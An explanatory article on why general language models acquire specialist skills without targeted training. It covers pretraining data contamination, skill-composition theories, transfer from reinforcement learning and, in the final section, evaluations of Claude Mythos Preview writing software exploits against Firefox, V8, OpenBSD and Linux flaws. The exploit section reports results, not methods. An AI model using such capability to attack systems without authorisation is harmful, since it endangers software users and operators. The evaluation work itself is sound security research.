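# When AI models become expert in fields they were not trained to specialise in

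## What does it mean to say a model was never trained for a skill?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a piece of text. After training on enough writing, it can answer questions, hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks using other programs. Developers build and offer the best-known models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, for many kinds of work. Some of these general-purpose models have nonetheless become good at things that normally take professional training, such as finding security holes in software, answering laboratory questions in chemistry or changing people's minds in an argument. Developers sometimes add that they did not train for this. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what training consists of and which of several things the developer means.

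### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer gathers a very broad collection of text and code, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

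p(s₁, …, sₙ) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) over the text, where s₁ to sₙ are the tokens, and a lower loss means better prediction. The formula has no term for any particular task.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves and what it does well. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

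The Allen Institute for AI has published its full training recipe, which most companies keep private. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, then a short stage for handling long documents. Post-training of their reasoning model had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. Preference tuning then shifts it towards the better answer in each of many pairs. The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (for example, by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known answer), and training makes successful attempts more likely. The survey *Agentic Large Language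 Models* (2026) notes that this removes the need for human feedback. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of building the base model, before post-training starts, but they chose its data with particular skills in mind and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. So even if a model had a skill before post-training, its developers may have trained it for that skill on purpose.

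Commercial training is more complicated still. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leading models go through many rounds of post-training, and some developers train separate specialist models, then merge their parameters into one general model. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that improvements come increasingly from post-training, the stage at which developers choose what the model practises.

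### Tasks from a prompt alone

Until about 2019, anyone who wanted a model to summarise or translate fine-tuned it on that task, typically with thousands of examples or more. Results from GPT-2 suggested that this might not always be necessary. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explains that GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and that text so varied contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". To get a summary, Radford and colleagues gave the model a news article followed by "TL;DR:", the abbreviation that internet users write before a short version of a long post. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. The model did better on a reading-comprehension test, where it matched or beat three of four older systems without using the more than 127,000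 question-and-answer pairs they had trained on. The researchers thought the results were far from usable in practice, but they were interested that a prompt could get the model to attempt a task at all.

GPT-3, released the following year, was over a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it without changing its parameters for any task. They gave it an instruction with no examples ("zero-shot"), one example, or as many as would fit in its input, usually between ten and a hundred ("few-shot"). On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with many. A fine-tuned system that could also look things up in a large library of documents scored 68.0%. On other tests, GPT-3 remained well behind fine-tuned systems.

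In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford named this class of system "foundation models", which they defined as models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. They saw the significance of these models partly in "emergence", meaning behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their example was GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, which they described as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

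### Three claims in one phrase

"Not specifically trained for" can carry at least three meanings, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Saying that a model was never trained for a skill can mean three things. The strongest claim is that the training data contained nothing about the field. A weaker claim is that the data included the field, but the developer prepared no special dataset for it, ran no fine-tuning on it and rewarded no tasks drawn from it. The weakest is that nobody set out to produce the skill, although the training tasks exercised it. For example, a model rewarded for repairing faulty programs gets practice in spotting faults, whatever its developer intended. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" its model to write software exploits, which is a claim of the second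 or third kind and doesn't imply that the training data contained nothing about exploits.

Here, a skill is untargeted if the developer made no dedicated effort to train it. The training data may still have contained any amount of relevant material. Skills that the model practised by accident while training on related tasks also count as untargeted, though it would be misleading to call them untrained.

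The reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the claim about intention. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on hard questions whose answers could be reliably checked automatically, during which the model began to verify its own work and reconsider its approach. The developers report that these habits "appeared to emerge organically". That may be so, but rewarding correct answers also indirectly rewards checking them. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work on such training starts from models whose earlier training data are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far the habits were already present in that data.

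A model trained on web text has almost always seen some examples of a skill it was "never trained for", though most people take the phrase to mean it saw none. For example, Radford and colleagues removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training data. They then gave the model a few pairs of English and French sentences and asked it to continue the pattern. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, GPT-2 got 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. From French into English it got 11.5, which beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired texts, though the best of those scored 33.5. The result surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector over the data and found about 10 megabytes of French. This was roughly one part in four thousand of the data, and 500 times less than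 earlier projects of this kind had used. Some of the French came with an English translation, because people who quote a French phrase in an English article tend to say what it means.

OpenAI dropped the language filter for GPT-3, and about 7% of the words in the model's training data were not English. With examples in the prompt, its French-to-English BLEU score rose to 39.2. OpenAI had still not built a translation dataset, but it is unclear how much translated text the training data already contained.

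Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that could also translate without dedicated training. They used a tool that labels the language of each token to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then converted each sentence in those passages into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired sentences across the two languages whose numbers were close. Only 0.34% of the passages in the data contained a translated pair, but in a collection of 780 billion tokens that came to more than 30 million pairs, with at least thousands for every language they examined. A conventional French-to-English system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of these pairs came within one point on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, of the same system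 trained on as many pairs from a standard translation dataset. Researchers usually prompt a model for a translation with the name of each language followed by a colon, and this format was among the most common ways the web text introduced translations.

PaLM's translation was untargeted, then, and there was nothing absent about it.

### What outsiders can check

Of the three claims, outsiders can test absence most directly, if they have the data. A single clear example refutes it. Confirming it is harder because search tools miss examples, and Briakou and colleagues present their own count as a lower bound. Two of the three researchers worked at Google and could search a collection that the public cannot.

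Outsiders can check claims about effort when the developer also releases its post-training data. The Olmo 3 datasets, for example, are public and target mathematics, coding, following instructions and conversation. For a few open models, outsiders can also test the model as it stood after each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with Olmo models and with Apertus, another family whose training data are known. If a skill appears only after one particular stage, that stage is the place to look for its cause. Outsiders can also examine which tasks a developer rewarded, if it publishes them, but they cannot test what its staff hoped to achieve.

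Hardly any of this is possible for the models that attract the most attention. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also went down. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it publishes scores. Radford and colleagues had at least attempted this for GPT-2, and found that an average of 3.2% of the eight-token sequences in common test sets also occurred in the training text. Readers who are told that a leading commercial model was never trained for some field therefore usually have to take the developer's word for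 it.

### Untargeted and sudden are different things

Even if a developer is right that it did not train a model for a skill, it doesn't follow that nobody could have predicted the skill, though much of the writing on the subject treats the two claims as one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), helps to separate them. It points out that a model's general loss is highly predictable. As developers add parameters, data and computing power in proportion, the loss falls along a smooth curve that has held over several orders of magnitude. Particular abilities need not follow that curve. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, but the figure was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather,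 where one day is harder to forecast than the average of a season. Any single task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly with little effect on the general loss.

They also described a kind of surprise unrelated to model size. Because a general model accepts any input, whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask. The game *AI Dungeon* used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss anything they liked. A more measurable case came a year later with PaLM, when the standard test understated a skill the model already had. With the usual prompt, PaLM produced text in the requested language only 69% of the time when translating out of English. The share rose to 97% when Briakou and colleagues wrote the language's name in that language ("Français:" for "French:").

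The word "emergent" now has two senses. Bommasani and colleagues used it to mean that nobody had built the behaviour in. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", which describes how the ability changes with model size. Researchers dispute how many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored. Neither property implies the other. GPT-3's training targeted neither translation nor three-digit addition. Brown and colleagues found that translation improved smoothly with model size in every language pair they tried. The ability to add three-digit numbers appeared abruptly.

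A skill can also appear suddenly when developers deliberately train for it. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on many tasks phrased as instructions, to make them follow new ones. This training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and helped only in a model roughly ten times larger. Another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, so the size threshold was not a fixed property of the skill.

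Wei and colleagues conflate the two ideas at one point, when they call abilities of this sort unpredictable partly because the tasks "are not explicitly included in pre-training". PaLM's training data contained 30 million examples of a task that nobody had explicitly included.

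## How can general training produce specialist skill?

PaLM's training data included translations, but that doesn't prove the model learned to translate from them. General training could produce a specialist skill in at least four ways. The data may include examples of the specialist work. The work may depend mostly on abilities the model can also learn from other kinds of text. A model may learn a procedure from some examples and apply it to new cases. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code may also improve a model's work in other fields. Researchers have some evidence on all four, though most of it comes from small models and fairly simple tasks.

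### Examples hidden in the data

To predict text well, a model needs to know a lot about what the text describes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the example of a conversation between two physicists, where the next word is hard to guess without knowing some physics. Similarly, a model does best at continuing "2534 + 7261 =" if it can add. Improving at either task slightly lowers the training loss, so pretraining rewards progress in every field the training data covers, and rewards it more in fields that appear often.

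Briakou and colleagues tested how much incidental examples matter by removing them. They trained two smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a sample of its data in which examples containing translations made up only 0.5% of the total. Then they trained both again, replacing those examples with text that mixed two languages but didn't translate between them. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, the 1-billion-parameter model's BLEU score for translating into English fell from 12.5 to 5.1. With five sample translations in the prompt, it still fell from 14.8 to 8.9. Removing the rest of the mixed-language text lowered the score by only another 1.2 points when the prompt had no samples, so most of the drop came from losing the translations.

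The 8-billion-parameter model depended much less on translations in its training data. When they were removed, its score fell from 24.0 to 22.2 with no examples in the prompt, and from 30.4 to 27.4 with five. Even a version trained almost entirely on English scored 17.3, though it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weak clues, such as similarities between related languages and the few foreign passages that the filters missed. (Such filtering failures also complicate attempts to keep hazardous topics out of training data.) The experiment covered only two model sizes, both far smaller than PaLM itself, and the larger model was probably undertrained. The results therefore don't show how much PaLM relied on the translations in its data.

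The number of incidental examples was also predictable. Across the 44 languages, the number of passages containing translations was strongly correlated (0.94) with the number of passages written only in that language. If other fields behave like this, a developer who collects more general text also collects more specialist examples at a fairly steady rate, even without intending to.

### Abilities that many fields share

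Working out a drug dose requires some pharmacology, but it also requires reading a table, converting units and multiplying. A model can learn those last three skills from text unrelated to medicine, so it might need only a little medical writing to learn the pharmacology.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) worked out mathematically how far this sharing could go. They picture language as a large set of basic skills and a far larger set of short texts, each of which takes k skills to understand. In one of their examples, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To know who "they" are, a reader has to understand pronouns, the word "because", and something about councils and demonstrations.

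The argument starts from an experimental formula for how a model's loss L falls as it gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D):

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.61 is loss that no model can avoid, because writers could have chosen other words. The remaining loss is avoidable and roughly halves when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes in understanding fall with the avoidable loss.

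Suppose a model misunderstands a share θ of the texts. Nobody knows which skills those mistakes involve. But if each text draws its k skills at random, the mistakes can't pile up on many skills at once. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of skills fail in no more than βθ of the texts that need them. Slightly rearranged, their condition for this is

H(θ) < kθ · KL(αβ ‖ α)

where H(θ) is the entropy (the uncertainty) of a yes-or-no event with probability θ, and KL measures how far one such probability is from another. For example, if a model misunderstands 10% of texts and each text takes eight skills, then at least 80% of skills fail in no more than about 31% of their texts. With sixteen skills per text, the limit drops to about 24%. Text that draws on more skills at once gives a stronger guarantee about each of them.

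The same theorem covers combinations of skills. Suppose a larger model makes half as many mistakes, and the texts are joined in pairs. A pair fails if either text fails, so the larger model's share of failed pairs is no higher than the smaller model's share of failed single texts. Each text uses k random skills, so a pair uses 2k, which can be grouped into k random pairs of skills. The theorem's guarantee about single skills in the smaller model therefore applies to pairs of skills in the larger one. A model with ten times the parameters and training data handles pairs as well as the original handled single skills. With a hundred times as much of both, it handles sets of four, and with a thousand times, sets of eight.

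Arora and Goyal give the example of a model that becomes good at each of 10,000 basic skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at using most combinations of eight of these skills. There are about 10³² ordered ways to choose eight skills out of 10,000, so the training data could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

This would explain how a model can do specialist work that it has never seen, but the theory depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that text mixes skills at random, which is probably untrue of specialist writing because the skills of a profession tend to occur together. Its guarantee also applies only to text resembling the training data. Arora and Goyal treat fields such as finance, science and mathematics as smaller clusters within that data, and they say that their theory cannot predict how quickly a model improves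 within each one.

Michaud and colleagues instead propose that a model learns separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. They assume that a model has either learned a unit or not, and that it learns the most useful units first. They also assume that the k-th most useful unit helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a constant. A model that has learned the first n units then has an avoidable loss proportional to n^−a. The total loss therefore falls smoothly as the model learns more units, even though it learns each one all at once.

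To check that this can happen, they trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles, some far more common than others. For each puzzle, a network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd number. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit this picture less closely. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by a small model and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most tokens, however, performance improved at several model sizes rather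 than at one, which fits the theory only if most predictions use many units. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

On this account, when a model learns a specialist skill depends on how often that skill helps to predict the training text. Anyone who could count this could forecast when the model would learn the skill. With the measured exponent, a model trained on ten times as much data would learn about eight times as many units, and the additional units would be rarer.

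This account treats skills as independent, though, so learning one doesn't help with another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may build on each other. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which a network starts learning one skill as it finishes another, and reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), later studies found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If so, the frequency of specialist text isn't enough to predict a specialist skill, because a model may already have learned most of what the skill requires from general text.

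Researchers have also looked for shared parts inside trained models. Each layer of Alibaba's model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 small sub-networks called experts, and the model normally uses eight of them for each token. *Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded which experts the model used on mathematics, code and graduate-level science questions. In most layers, the busiest experts differed by field. One was active on 66.9% of tokens in code tasks but rarely active in the other fields. A few were busy in every field, including one that mostly processed words at which a line of reasoning branches. But heavy use is a poor guide to importance, because removing the busy mathematics experts one at a time usually hardly changed the model's output.

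Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that some of the components that helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recognise medical jargon also helped it with jargon from materials science. This is only modest evidence of shared specialist knowledge, because recognising that a word is technical takes much less knowledge than understanding it.

### A task with eight steps

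If specialist work reuses general abilities, a moderate improvement in them can make a large difference to whole tasks. Suppose a task has eight steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds at each independently with probability p. It completes the task with probability p⁸, which is about 6% when p is 70% and about 43% when p is 90%. The improvement makes the model more than seven times as likely to finish, without any training on the task. An all-or-nothing score would make this change look sudden.

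The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are, because some tasks are harder than others. If a model could do every step of 70% of tasks and no step of the rest, it would still succeed at 70% of steps, but it would complete 70% of tasks instead of 6%. A model that notices its mistakes can also do better. If it retried each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step would rise from 70% to 91%, and its chance of completing the task from 6% to 47%.

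Combining steps can also be difficult in itself. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on two mathematical skills separately, leaving out any problem that required both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill. If success on one skill were independent of success on the other, models with those scores would solve at least 48% of problems that needed both, but in almost all cases the models failed to transfer the skills to these problems.

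*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks. One reason is that in real work, the result of one step often determines what the next step should be.

A few examples of how to combine skills may be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. When the model had first been trained to imitate worked solutions to two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could already solve the individual parts. The researchers note, however, that in an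 earlier study reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

These experiments don't refute Arora and Goyal's theory, which assumes text in which skills are already mixed. But they suggest that the mixing matters, and that a model can learn all the parts of a specialist skill and still be unable to perform it.

### Procedures applied to new cases

A model could answer a specialist question by recalling an answer from its training data, or by applying a method that it learned from other examples. To tell these apart, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which training documents had shaped a model's answers. Retraining the model without each document would settle the matter, but it would cost far too much. They instead used influence functions, which estimate how an answer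 would change if training had given a document slightly more weight:

influence = −∇f · M⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇f measures how the answer's log-probability changes with the model's parameters, ∇L measures how the document's loss changes with them, and M describes the curvature of the overall training loss.

Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million documents from their pretraining data. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. Then they searched for each answer among the 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical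 ones.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the answer in the 5 million documents, but not in the most influential ones. Explanations of the method did rank highly. For the slope questions, documents giving the procedure as a formula or as code were in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions in the same way, but this correlation mostly disappeared between different kinds of mathematical question. The models seem to have learned procedures that work with new numbers, but this result gives little evidence that learning one procedure helped with another. Code may be an exception, because it was over-represented among influential documents for every kind of mathematical question, although it was also over-represented among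 those that made the right answers less likely.

The study has important limits. The researchers searched only 5 million documents, a small sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rarer and more influential ones. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning and chose types of question that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Professional work may depend on recall much more than school mathematics does.

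Other researchers have tested whether procedures help more widely by training models on procedures alone. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models learned from abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms before they learned from ordinary text, code or mathematics. The early training improved later learning in all three. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of sequence improved different algorithmic abilities. Practice with abstract procedures can therefore help models learn material that looks nothing like it, but which abilities improve depends on the procedure.

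### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Mathematics and code supply many problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training helps in other fields. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding one for correct final answers and teaching the other to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

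| Test (score in %) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Healthcare exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

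Both methods brought large gains in science and planning, but only reinforcement learning improved programming. It barely changed performance on healthcare questions or instruction-following, while imitation made both worse. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did, which may be why it did so little damage. When they tested more than 20 existing reasoning models, most of those that were good at mathematics had failed to carry their gains to other fields, though models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more.

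Some of these gains may come from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. A base model can reach the right answer and still be marked wrong for writing it in the wrong form. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements improved from 13% to 55% on a standard mathematics test after the imitation stage, then to 65% after reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the starting score was low largely because the base model failed to use the required answer format, which the imitation stage taught it, so only the last ten points count as transfer. The planning score in Huan and colleagues' experiment also started very low and rose sharply under both training methods, so formatting may have played a part there too.

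In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. The six fields were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do without running it, and answering questions about tables. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another field, but they improved little at the other three unless they trained on them directly.

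In zebra puzzles, the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six fields, including these puzzles, scored 39.4 on them. Three models of the same size, built from the same base model but trained on mathematics or science, scored 1.0 or less.

Transfer also depended on difficulty. Training in other fields improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on hard ones. Harder practice problems made transfer less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, its score on competition problems rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

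Cheng and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on almost anything improves mathematics, code and science because the models saw so much of these subjects in pretraining, and the training makes them use what they already know. In support of this, the 7-billion-parameter base model did as well as the trained one on competition mathematics when given 64 attempts at each problem. On zebra puzzles, however, the trained model could solve problems that the base model couldn't. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested the idea by controlling what the model saw at every stage of training. Reinforcement learning reliably carried a skill to a new context, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

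Other studies found less transfer, or transfer that ran in only one direction:

- In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores in mathematics by 1.74 points and lowered them elsewhere by 0.31. The gap widened with further training.
- *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics also improved their choices in code, but practice on code did little for mathematics, perhaps because software tests miss some errors and so give a less reliable reward.
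- *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared mathematics and code with open-ended requests, whose answers no program can mark as right or wrong. Training on chat, with a second model scoring the answers, helped mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Rewards from an automatic checker brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whichever prompts the researchers used.

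All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most tested them on short questions rather than long tasks. Their results differ considerably on how much transfer to expect, but the fields that gained least tended to be rare in pretraining data or to have answers that are hard to check automatically.

### Where each mechanism predicts gains

If specialist skill comes from specialist text that happens to be in the training data, models should improve only in the fields that text covers, and more in fields with more text. For training data drawn from much of the web, that would still include most subjects people write about. If the skill comes from reusing learned procedures, models should improve on new cases of familiar methods. Those cases are also close to the training data, although code may teach methods that apply more widely.

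If specialist skill comes from shared abilities, gains should be broad, including in fields where nobody prepared any training. Better general reliability should help most with long tasks, as long as the model has also learned to combine the steps. Transfer from reinforcement learning should produce broad gains among subjects that pretraining covered well, and small ones elsewhere. For example, rewarding a model for correct mathematics should improve its answers in a well-documented science long before it helps with a kind of puzzle the model has hardly ever seen.

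## Did the ability to write software exploits arise without being trained for?

The best-known claim that a model gained a skill without being trained for it concerns computer security. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that this general-purpose model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write programs to exploit them. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. It did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access.

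### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, such as a missing check on the length of incoming data. A person or a model can find one by reading the code, or by running the program on unusual inputs until something goes wrong. An exploit uses the flaw to make the system do something it should not, such as carry out an attacker's commands.

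Turning a flaw into a working exploit can take a lot of work. Many flaws only crash the program, and browsers and operating systems have several layers of defence, so an attacker may need to combine three or four flaws to get past them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes an exploit from a "proof-of-concept", which shows only that a flaw is real and that some input can reach it.

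In 2024, models had little ability to find or exploit software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that has tested models on security tasks since 2023, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the best models of 2024 could barely complete tasks meant for beginners. By early 2026, models had become good at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic described its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

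### Anthropic's tests

One experiment measured exploitation alone. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Mozilla's Firefox browser that runs programs from web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then had its models try to turn these flaws into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The test imitated one component of Firefox without the barrier that normally separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so the exploits would not have been enough on their own to break into an ordinary user's machine.

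A second test covered both finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that automatically tests such software for crashes. The models made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where the software accepts input. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

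| Worst crash achieved | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused just over twice as many minor crashes as the older models. The only result it achieved that they could not was at the highest severity level, which it reached on about one entry point in 700.

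Two academic benchmarks published soon afterwards gave similar results. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws that Google has since fixed in V8, the component that runs web programs in Chrome. Each model receives the flawed version and the fix, and software checks how much control the model gains. Cheng and colleagues report that every model could trigger the flaws, but only two went on to run code of their own choosing. Mythos Preview did so for 21 of the 41 flaws, and one other model did so for two, using an unpublished scaffold.

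ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours per task and some of the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that at most about 584 of the flaws can lead to a working exploit. Mythos Preview therefore exploited roughly 27% of that maximum.

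### Could the model have remembered the answers?

Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of flaws after developers fix them, and a model's training data may include these accounts. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux and, in a few cases, it referred to published walkthroughs.

They therefore had the model look for flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have remembered from its training data. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that testers have run on millions of random files. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working exploit for it with no human help after the first request. Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human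 guidance.

The model found many flaws that would let an attacker write to the Linux kernel's memory from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. When Anthropic published the results, outsiders could check only a fraction of them, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found and Anthropic withheld details of the rest.

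The model can't have recalled a new flaw from its training data, but it could still have learned the kind of flaw and the method of attack there. Carlini and colleagues accept this, describing the techniques as well understood and adding that most human experts also reuse known ones. Exploit writing would then resemble the arithmetic that Ruis and colleagues studied, where models seemed to apply a learned procedure to new numbers.

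One ExploitBench result is harder to explain this way. The public exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had already discussed the approach Mythos Preview used in private with an earlier exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on it.

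Later tests used recent flaws to limit how much models could rely on recall. Anthropic assembled 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. All 12 were reported after the models' training data ended. In a simulation, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed at all of them. OpenAI also used recent flaws to test GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Recall may explain some of the difference. But OpenAI rebuilt the test because the old one no longer distinguished between strong models, so the new flaws may also be harder.

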